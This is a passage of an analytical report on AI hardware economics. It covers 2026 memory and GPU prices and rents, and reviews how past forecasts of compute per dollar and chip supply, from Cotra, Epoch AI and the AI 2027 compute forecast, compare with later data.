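TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 percent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to newer, more expensive types. For HBM4, the type that Rubin uses, TrendForce forecasts $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, up from $2.05 in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*. Samsung reportedly asked for $4 to $5, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*, but contract prices may differ.

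Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4, according to *NVIDIA's $68B quarter puts token economics at the center of R&D computing* (Buntz, 2026). Its memory therefore costs about $4,700 at the 2026 price and would cost $6,900 to $12,700 at the forecast prices. The increase of $2,200 to $7,900 is far more than the total cost of a B200's logic dies.

Chip designers have responded by considering less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned stacks of 12 memory layers for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, but began evaluating stacks of 8 in the third quarter of 2026. The smaller stack costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*, because every stack needs a base die however many layers it has. The buyer would get a third less memory and pay only 20 to 27 percent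 less for it. Peak speed per dollar would not reflect this loss, although memory often limits how fast a chip can run a language model.

Some forecasts of the memory boom look too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50 percent in 2027. Their spending on everything else would shrink by about 9 percent that year. Nvidia, which gets more than half of its data center revenue from the largest cloud companies, expects its own sales to grow by 75 percent in the financial year that covers most of 2027. Memory inside Nvidia's products may explain part of the difference, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile.

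Nvidia absorbed some of the increase in 2026. It kept the prices in orders it had already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Its costs would then rise from about 25 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. Huang announced the lower margins in August (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). Nvidia plans new prices for the following financial year to recover part of the difference, so the protection for buyers is temporary.

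### Rubin prices, rents and tokens in late 2026

Rubin began shipping in volume in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and brought in nearly $20 billion. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, but the bank Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies pay $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. The bank puts the price of a whole rack of 72 at about $7.8 million, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. A GB300 rack costs about $4 million. In the bank's estimate, GPU costs rise by 57 percent and memory costs by 435 percent, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Memory therefore accounts for about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase, and the GPUs for about $1.4 million.

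Rubin is still the better purchase by its listed specifications. Hashrate Index lists it at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). The B300 does about 14,000 trillion.

| Rubin relative to GB300 | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Speed per dollar, price of the GPU alone | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Speed per dollar, price of the whole rack | 1.3 | 1.8 |

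The bottom row matters most to a cloud company, because it has to buy the rack. A rack that trains models 2.5 times as fast costs almost twice as much, so most of the gain in training speed goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. Nvidia projects a far larger gain on reasoning tasks, with a cost per token one-tenth of Blackwell's, but this is the seller's own figure and includes the effects of better memory and networking.

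Companies that rent chips are getting less computing for their money. From January to October 2026, rents rose 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A dollar spent renting a B200 therefore buys less than half as much computing as it did in January. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list prices by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, with the largest increase on the B300, from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour.

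The direction of rents is clearer than their exact level. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ornn's rate was $3.28 in early September, up 22 percent in a month, after companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to older ones.

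Owners of older chips have therefore received a gain they did not pay for. An H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 and rented out nonstop at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year before running costs. Nvidia also gets part of the rent through $32 billion in agreements with smaller cloud companies, which give it a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum.

People who use AI models, by contrast, are paying less per token. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Token prices can fall while rental rates rise if newer chips, better software and smaller models produce many more tokens per hour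 of chip time. Kress did not separate these causes, so the 60 percent figure does not measure how much cheaper hardware has become.

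## Forecasts of 2020 to 2023: computing power from budgets and price trends

To forecast AI progress from computing power, a forecaster has to know how much computing a company will be able to afford. Between 2020 and 2023, forecasters folded chip prices, rents and number formats into one quantity, the number of operations that a dollar buys. They multiplied it by the money a company would spend to train one AI model:

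training computation (FLOP) = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar is a chip's peak speed times its utilization (the share of peak speed that real programs reach) times the seconds it runs, divided by the cost of that time. Nvidia's V100, its leading AI chip of 2017, does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. At a utilization of one third, it performs 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. If the hour costs $1.50, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations.

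### Cotra's price trend

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started from that figure of 10¹⁷ in a 2020 report that became the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and then when somebody could afford it. The estimates of the computation needed ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, while the budget and the price of computation each followed a single trend line.

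In Cotra's forecast, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. That amount doubles every 2.5 years, but its growth slows as it nears a cap of 10²⁴, which it would otherwise reach in about 2078. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. It then grows with that economy, at 3 percent a year.

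In 2025 the two trends give a largest run of 10⁹ dollars × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten years later, spending is 32 times as high and a dollar buys 16 times as much computation, so the largest run is 512 times as large.

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between Moore's law and the slower trend from about 2008 to 2018, when FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a forum reply, quotes Cotra's three reasons for it at length. Recent data usually deserve more weight than old data. But the faster trend before 2008 had lasted much longer and had survived several changes of technology, so Cotra did not want to extrapolate one slow decade over the next fifty years. An adviser also pointed out that the improvement from Nvidia's V100 to its new A100 suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

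Cotra also sketched where the gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) lists the factors for roughly the next 20 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with shorter number formats and better communication | 6 |
| Chipmakers recover research costs over more years as progress slows | 2 |
| Buyers spread the price of a chip over more years | 2 |
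| Economies of scale, more specialization and closer optimization | 2 |
| Product | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is 28 percent a year, slightly less than the 32 percent that a 2.5-year doubling time implies. Better chips account for a factor of 18 of the gain and cheaper chips for a factor of 8. Cotra expected the split to shift back toward lower cost once engineers ran out of ways to make chips faster, because designs would then stay current for longer and makers and buyers could spread their costs over more years.

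### Small differences in the rate

| Growth in FLOP per dollar per year | Doubling time | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 25 years | Years to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4.1 years | 5 | 69 | 27 |
| 27% | 2.9 years | 11 | 390 | 19 |
| 32% | 2.5 years | 16 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54 | 21,000 | 12 |

Cotra's rate is 32 percent a year. Sceptics writing in 2023 estimated 27 percent, a forecasting tournament in 2022 implied 18 percent, and Epoch AI's sales-weighted trend for AI chips since 2023 is 49 percent. After ten years of growth at 49 percent, the same money would buy about five times as much computing power as it would at 27 percent, and after 25 years more than 50 times as much.

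The forum reply's main complaint was that Cotra entered each of these rates as a single number. The final probabilities reflected the huge uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI needs, but not the uncertainty about prices, spending or algorithms. Cotra had warned readers that these inputs were tentative and had published a spreadsheet where they could enter their own.

### The starting point and the forecasting tournament

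In 2022 Cotra kept the same rate of improvement but raised the starting point. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* says the 2020 figure should have been nearly ten times as high. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, big companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and utilization had improved from a third to about a half. Together these changes give a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, which raises the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, the correction equals eight years of progress.

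A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in the same year produced much lower figures. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants predicted the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's units. They come to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024 and a doubling time of 4.1 years, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5 years.

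The tournament's question explains part of the gap. It used a chip's retail price at launch, without the discounts that large companies get, and counted ordinary FLOP/s, without gains that only AI programs can use. Some participants also worked from outdated prices, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available. For the decades after 2030, the disagreement was mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing would arrive.

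The estimates vary by a factor of about ten. Real costs in 2026 vary by a factor of nearly seven, depending on whether a company buys or rents its chips:

| FLOP per dollar | Value |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Superforecasters' median for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best GPU | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Nvidia B200 bought for $35,000, run for four years at half its peak speed | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |
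| Nvidia B200 rented at $6.75 an hour, run at half its peak speed | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The two B200 rows use the chip's 16-bit speed without skipped zeros. The purchase figure leaves out servers and electricity, and including them would lower it noticeably. By this estimate, Cotra's 2022 correction was about right for a company that buys its chips. Cotra's original method, with rental prices and a utilization of one third, gives 4.4 × 10¹⁷ for the rented B200, almost exactly the 2020 forecast for 2025. The match is mostly luck, because rents for that chip more than doubled between January and October 2026.

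Replacing Cotra's inputs for prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians lowered the probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 from about 46 to 20 percent, and moved the median date from about 2050 to 2090. Spending mattered even more than price. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had already spent $50 million on GPT-4 in 2022. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* (2023), Hadshar gave the tournament's price forecasts little weight because the figures for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong. She chose the fastest rate in the tournament's range, which is close to Cotra's.

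### Epoch AI's model of the limits of GPUs

Cotra's cap of 10²⁴ was a judgment about the far future. In 2022 Epoch AI tried to derive a limit for GPUs from the size of transistors. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and proceeds in four steps:

1. From 21 candidate features, choose those that best explain a GPU's speed. Two were enough, the size of the transistors and the number of cores.
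2. Extend the past trend in each feature.
3. Stop the transistors from shrinking at a size between about 0.7 and 3 nanometers, the range that physicists' estimates suggest. Let the number of cores keep growing until each core has as few transistors as seems workable. The leanest core in the data had 600,000.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with different limits and trends.

In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion operations a second) in 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary circuits.

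The close fit is less informative than it seems. Core count alone explains 94 percent of the variation in speed, and transistor size alone explains about half. But peak speed is the number of arithmetic units times the clock rate, and clock rates have changed little, so core count predicts speed almost by definition. The model also measures transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process. Epoch AI found that these names had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor well, but Dally's figures for wire spacing show that real dimensions have shrunk much less than the names imply. A limit of 0.7 nanometers on the process name is therefore a weak guide to how many transistors a chip can hold.

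So far, chips have stayed within the forecast on Epoch AI's terms. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090, a 2025 graphics card, does about 105 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit circuits, just inside the bottom of the range. If 32-bit speed keeps growing at the 28 percent a year that Epoch AI found, cards would reach the top of the range in about 2034.

AI chips, however, had exceeded the forecast before the limit could matter. The B200 of 2024 does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Most of that speed comes from tensor cores, which the model excludes. Stacking transistors in layers could also raise the limit, as Epoch AI acknowledges, while heat might lower it.

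Epoch AI also converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years of use, but the calculation appears to omit the price of the chip. A GPU that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²³ in three years. If it costs $1,000, that is 10²⁰ operations per dollar. Cotra's revised trend would reach that level before 2040. If AI had stayed with ordinary 32-bit circuits, the plateau would have come decades before Cotra's cap.

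### The objection from the cost of transistors

Speed per dollar is the number of transistors per dollar times the speed per transistor. For decades, much of the growth came from cheaper transistors. If transistors stop getting cheaper, all further gains must come from raising the speed per transistor, and designers can remove a given inefficiency only once.

The forum reply to Cotra applied this pessimism to the price trend. It cited an estimate that computing prices had halved only every 3.5 years over the previous decade, attributed this slow pace to the end of Dennard scaling, and argued that there was no reason to expect engineers to find a faster path. It put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80 percent.

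A commenter who works in the chip industry argued that the cost of a leading factory must stop growing at its current rate well before 2080. That cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. Another commenter answered that each factory also produces more, which holds down the cost per chip. The first replied that this works only as long as the industry can afford whole factories, because half a factory produces much less than half the output.

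Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the objection with actual prices. They compared Nvidia servers containing eight V100, A100 or H100 chips, launched in about 2017, 2020 and 2023. In 2023 dollars, the servers cost $183,000, $226,000 and $349,000. From the A100 to the H100, the number of transistors rose by half but the price rose slightly more, so the price per transistor went up by about 4 percent. Speed per dollar still grew 2.1-fold in three years, which they put at 27 percent a year. They noted that this matched the long-run rate of about 26 percent in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 GPUs.

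They split the H100's gain in speed into a factor of 1.5 from transistor density, 1.4 from a faster clock and 1.5 from more operations per transistor in each clock cycle. They expected density to grow more slowly and the clock to contribute almost nothing. The remaining source of gains was chip design, which they thought would supply less than a tenfold gain over 15 years.

Their table also seems to show progress slowing, from a 4.1-fold gain in speed per dollar between the first two chips to a 2.1-fold gain between the last two. But the speeds for the A100 and H100 appear to include skipped zeros, which the V100 could not skip. Without that doubling, the two steps look different:

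| Step | Transistors per dollar | Speed per transistor | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100, as listed | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| V100 to A100, without skipped zeros | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| A100 to H100 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Speed per dollar then grew at the same rate in both steps. The whole gain came from cheaper transistors in the first step and from more computation per transistor in the second. This supports the sceptics' claim that transistors had stopped getting cheaper, but not their inference that total progress was slowing.

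Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that price is a poor measure of cost here, since Nvidia sets the price of an old chip to compete with the new one. The H100's successor, the B200, showed how little the price of a transistor depends on the cost of making it. The B200 has two large dies instead of one, and at $35,000 it costs about a third more than the H100 did in 2025. Buyers got more transistors per dollar although the manufacturing process had hardly changed, and the logic dies account for less than 3 percent of the price.

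Their stronger argument concerned electricity, which was about 10 percent of the cost of running an A100. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only to 19 percent, a fivefold gain. Even free chips would give no more than a tenfold gain. Cheaper chips therefore contribute less than the factor of 8 in Cotra's breakdown, unless they also use less power per operation.

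Still, the two sides largely agreed about hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated a 38-fold gain in speed per dollar over 15 years and considered anything from 10- to 100-fold reasonable. Cotra's rate gives a 64-fold gain over the same period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a probability below 1 percent mainly because they thought human-level AI would need far more computation per task and they multiplied ten uncertain conditions together.

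### Veedrac's case for continued gains

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer, had argued the opposite in 2021. The density of the best chips had doubled about every 2.5 years for 50 years, with little deviation, through several crises that were expected to end the trend. The industry's roadmap allowed for about 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips of the time by around 2028, before counting any gains from stacking transistors in layers. If transistors stopped shrinking, AI companies could buy more silicon, because they had the money and the motive.

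*The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's own review, found that the argument about density had held up poorly. TSMC's 3 nm process raised the density of the best chips by only about 35 percent, largely because SRAM stopped shrinking, and Veedrac regretted not seeing how important that would be. The roadmap had also delayed a wiring dimension from 2028 to 2033. But specialized circuits and numbers with fewer bits had sped up AI chips so quickly that the effect of density could not be isolated. Veedrac judged the prediction about buying more silicon correct.

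The best short forecast came from a commenter on the forum reply to Cotra, who wrote that the price of computing in general might halve only every 3.5 years, but that specialized chips, better networks and calculating with less precise numbers should make the price of AI computing fall faster for perhaps ten years. General-purpose processors did improve slowly, as forecast in the reply, but AI chips improved faster.

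### How the forecast turned out

In 2025 John Crox compared Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also applied the results to Cotra's forecast. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and FLOP per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result.

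| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| The two combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the combined forecast divided by its algorithmic part. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

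We can check the identity itself against more recent data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the 5-fold annual growth in training computation that Epoch AI measures. Total spending on computing by the companies that train the largest models has grown about as fast as training costs, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, although those totals include the cost of serving customers.

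The match is weak evidence for the price trend, because most of the growth in training computation comes from spending. If performance per dollar grew 27 percent a year instead of 49, the calculation would give 4.4-fold growth, which is also close to 5. Working backwards, if training computation grows 4.5- to 5.5-fold a year and cost grows 3.4- to 3.6-fold, performance per dollar could be growing anywhere from 25 to 62 percent a year. The periods also differ, since the data on training runs go back to 2020 and the 49 percent covers only the years since 2023.

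For the same reason, the early argument over Cotra's rate had almost no practical effect. From 2020 to 2026, a doubling time of 2.5 years gives a 5.3-fold gain, and the sceptics' 3.5 years gives a 3.3-fold gain. Training budgets grew fast enough to make up the difference in less than five months.

Cotra's rate was about right, or slightly low, but the gains have not been divided among their sources as Cotra expected. Cotra expected transistors to supply a factor of 3 over 20 years, and Dally estimates that they did so in only 12. Short number formats, which Cotra counted among the gains from design, also arrived early. The factor of 8 Cotra expected from cheaper chips has hardly begun to appear, because the prices of leading chips have risen and Nvidia's margin remains high.

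This could mean that progress will slow, because chipmakers have used up gains that the forecast spread over two decades. Or the cheaper chips may still be to come, for instance if competition cuts Nvidia's margin. It is too early to tell, six years into a fifty-year forecast. Cotra's more general reason, that one slow decade should not outweigh a longer history, has held up better than the list of sources.

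The price trend will matter much more once budgets stop growing so fast. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra assumed, and spending doubled every two years, it would reach a limit of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $300 billion, in about 2041. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about 2030. After that, spending would grow at 3 percent a year, and at Cotra's price trend training computation would grow by only 36 percent a year, instead of 5-fold. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* similarly suggests that, if AI doesn't transform the economy first, its progress may again depend heavily on the slower improvement of hardware.

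The identity also treats the price of computing as independent of how much companies want to spend. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that in 2026 the spot price, which customers pay when they rent without a long contract, was 40 percent higher than in February. It argues that an H100 that could do the work of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price. Rents would then follow what a chip can earn, so FLOP per dollar could fall even while chips improve, and a larger budget would buy less computing than the forecasts of 2020 to 2023 assumed.

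## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026: computing power from chip supply and electricity

A forecast that multiplies a budget by the price of computing assumes that anyone with money can buy chips and find the power to run them. By 2025 the leading AI companies had the money, but their suppliers could not make chips fast enough. Some forecasters therefore began to count chips and electricity as well as dollars. In this method,

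computing power = the smallest of (budget × FLOP/s per dollar), (chip output × FLOP/s per unit of silicon) and (power supply × FLOP/s per watt)

Suppose a cloud company has $50 billion, a contract for 20,000 wafers and a site with one gigawatt of power to install Nvidia's B200 chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running set of notes on AI scaling, puts the full cost of each chip in a large data center at about $105,000, roughly a third of which pays for the building, cooling and power equipment. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts each chip's power draw at 1.7 kilowatts, including the equipment around it. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer yields 38 working dies, enough for 19 chips, since each B200 has two dies.

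| Limit | What the company has | What one chip takes | Chips it can install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $50 billion | $105,000 | 476,000 |
| Wafers | 20,000 | 1/19 of a wafer | 380,000 |
| Electricity | 1 gigawatt | 1.7 kilowatts | 588,000 |

The company gets 380,000 chips, or about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Wafer supply sets this limit, so another $10 billion or another power plant would add no chips. Twice as many wafers would raise the total only to 476,000 chips, because the company would then run out of money.

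### One shrink under three limits

The gain in computing from a shrink depends on which resource is scarce. The next table shows how much computing N2P gives per unit of each scarce resource, with N3E equal to 1. It uses TSMC's figures for the move from N3E to N2P (1.2 times the logic density, with either 18 percent more speed or 36 percent less power), both reported prices of a 3 nm wafer, and a price of about $30,000 for an N2 wafer.

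| Computing per unit of | Gain taken as lower power | Gain taken as speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar of silicon, 3 nm wafer at $20,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Dollar of silicon, 3 nm wafer at $26,000 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Wafer | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| Watt | 1.56 | 1.18 |

If the designer takes the gain as lower power, a dollar of silicon buys up to 20 percent less logic than before, but a wafer holds 20 percent more logic and the chip does 56 percent more work per watt. A company short of wafers would rather take the gain as speed, but the chip then gives off 20 percent more heat per square millimeter. These figures are for logic alone. A chip with the usual share of on-chip memory becomes only 1.15 times as dense, which lowers every figure in the table except those per watt by about 4 percent.

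Buyers pay for whole chips, though, and wafers that cost 50 percent more add only 1.6 to 9 percent to the price of a $35,000 chip, depending on how Nvidia passes on the increase. With 1.2 times the logic, the chip does 10 to 18 percent more arithmetic per dollar. But if it also needs 20 percent more memory to keep the extra logic busy, the memory adds 12 percent to the price at the same margin, and the gain per dollar disappears. The shrink may therefore give almost no extra computing to a buyer limited by money, although it gives 1.56 times as much to a buyer limited by power.

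### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean wrote the *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Dean describes the sections on how companies will use their computing power as guesses. The section on chip production is better supported because it starts from public reports about suppliers.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. That rate is the product of a 1.35-fold yearly gain in speed per unit of silicon and a 1.65-fold yearly gain in the area of silicon produced.

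Dean calculated the 1.35 from Nvidia's leading chips:

1. An H100 does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Dean expected Rubin, the leading chip of 2027, to do 6,000 trillion.
2. Part of that sixfold gain comes from using more silicon. The B200 has twice the die area of the H100, and Dean expected Rubin to have 1.2 times the area of the B200, which makes 2.4 times in total.
3. Speed per unit of area therefore rises by 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5.
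4. Spread over three years, a 2.5-fold gain is about 1.35-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's historical trend.

Without the correction, the forecast would count the extra silicon twice. A wafer yields fewer chips when each chip is larger, and Dean's production figures already include the whole area.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that moving Nvidia's chips from TSMC's 4 nm process to its 3 nm process gives a 1.7-fold gain. Dean expected most of that gain to come from higher density, but the step made a typical chip only about 1.3 times as dense. Rubin's listed training speed in 4-bit operations is 3.5 times the B200's, well above the 2.4-fold gain that Dean expected at 16 bits. The gain at 16 bits may be smaller, because Nvidia has favored 4-bit arithmetic in its recent designs.

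| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| New computing power (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for AI data centers (gigawatts) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

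To forecast production, Dean looked for the scarcest input. Advanced packaging, which joins logic dies and memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory had both expanded 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but suppliers planned to expand by only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected them to exceed those plans and double capacity each year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer chips need taller memory stacks and more difficult packages, which gave growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

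Logic wafers were not scarce in this forecast. In 2023 TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes, enough for 70 million working dies the size of an H100, and AI chips used at most 3 percent of those wafers. The 25 million dies forecast for 2027 would need only 36 percent of the 2023 capacity. AI chip output could therefore grow much faster than factory capacity, because AI companies could take wafers that phone and PC makers would otherwise have used.

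The area of silicon used for AI chips can grow this fast only until those chips take most of the wafers. Dean expected its growth to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when wafers become the limit. If speed per unit of area kept improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. Better chips would then account for 57 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, up from 37 percent.

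### How the forecast compares with the count

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, reported that the chips sold so far totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Data centers need time to install what they buy, so perhaps 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

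Dean's 18 million is thus close to the number sold, but breaking the total into years shows that the agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024. The other figures in its column follow from these two rates and the 20 million.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Implied by Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
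| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4 | about 2 |
| Added in 2024 | 5 | about 5 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |

Dean started with too many old chips and then expected too little growth. Some of the early gap may exist because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other makers. The uncertainty is also larger than the difference between the two totals. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

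Growth since then has been somewhat faster than forecast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Dean's figures for new computing power imply 2.2- to 2.4-fold. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock to about 53 million, a third more than Dean's 40 million. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

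The forecast's accuracy is weak evidence that Dean divided the growth correctly between better chips and more silicon. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's installed computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so extending that trend in April 2025 would have been about as accurate.

Dean was further off on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, and that a data center draws about twice as much as its chips, for a total of more than 20 gigawatts. Dean expected a larger stock of chips to need only 15 gigawatts. The difference is mostly overhead. Dean allowed 1,000 watts of data center power for each H100, which is about 1.4 times the chip's 700-watt rating instead of twice.

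Spending also rose faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Spending has exceeded the forecast by more than computing power has, as one would expect when the makers of scarce parts raise their prices.

These totals measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a good guide for training but a poorer one for running finished models. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The capacity measure also counts memory and the links between chips, which Nvidia and others have greatly improved in their latest systems. A forecast based on FLOP/s per unit of silicon would have missed much of that gain.

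### What limited chip output in 2025

Epoch AI compared the amount of each input that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025 with the world's supply. It shifted the dates to match production, because factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and join them to memory about 8 weeks before it ships.

| Input | World supply for 2025 chips | Share the four designers used |
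|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Logic wafers at 3 to 5 nm | 3.2 to 3.5 million | about 12% |

Dean's forecast of 9 million H100-sized dies implies a logic share of 10 to 13 percent, depending on the estimate of total supply, so it was right that the slack was in logic wafers. A high share of this kind of packaging or memory shows that AI chip designers could not get more by outbidding other industries, as they could with logic wafers, and had to wait for new factories. It does not prove that either input limited output, since almost nobody else buys them.

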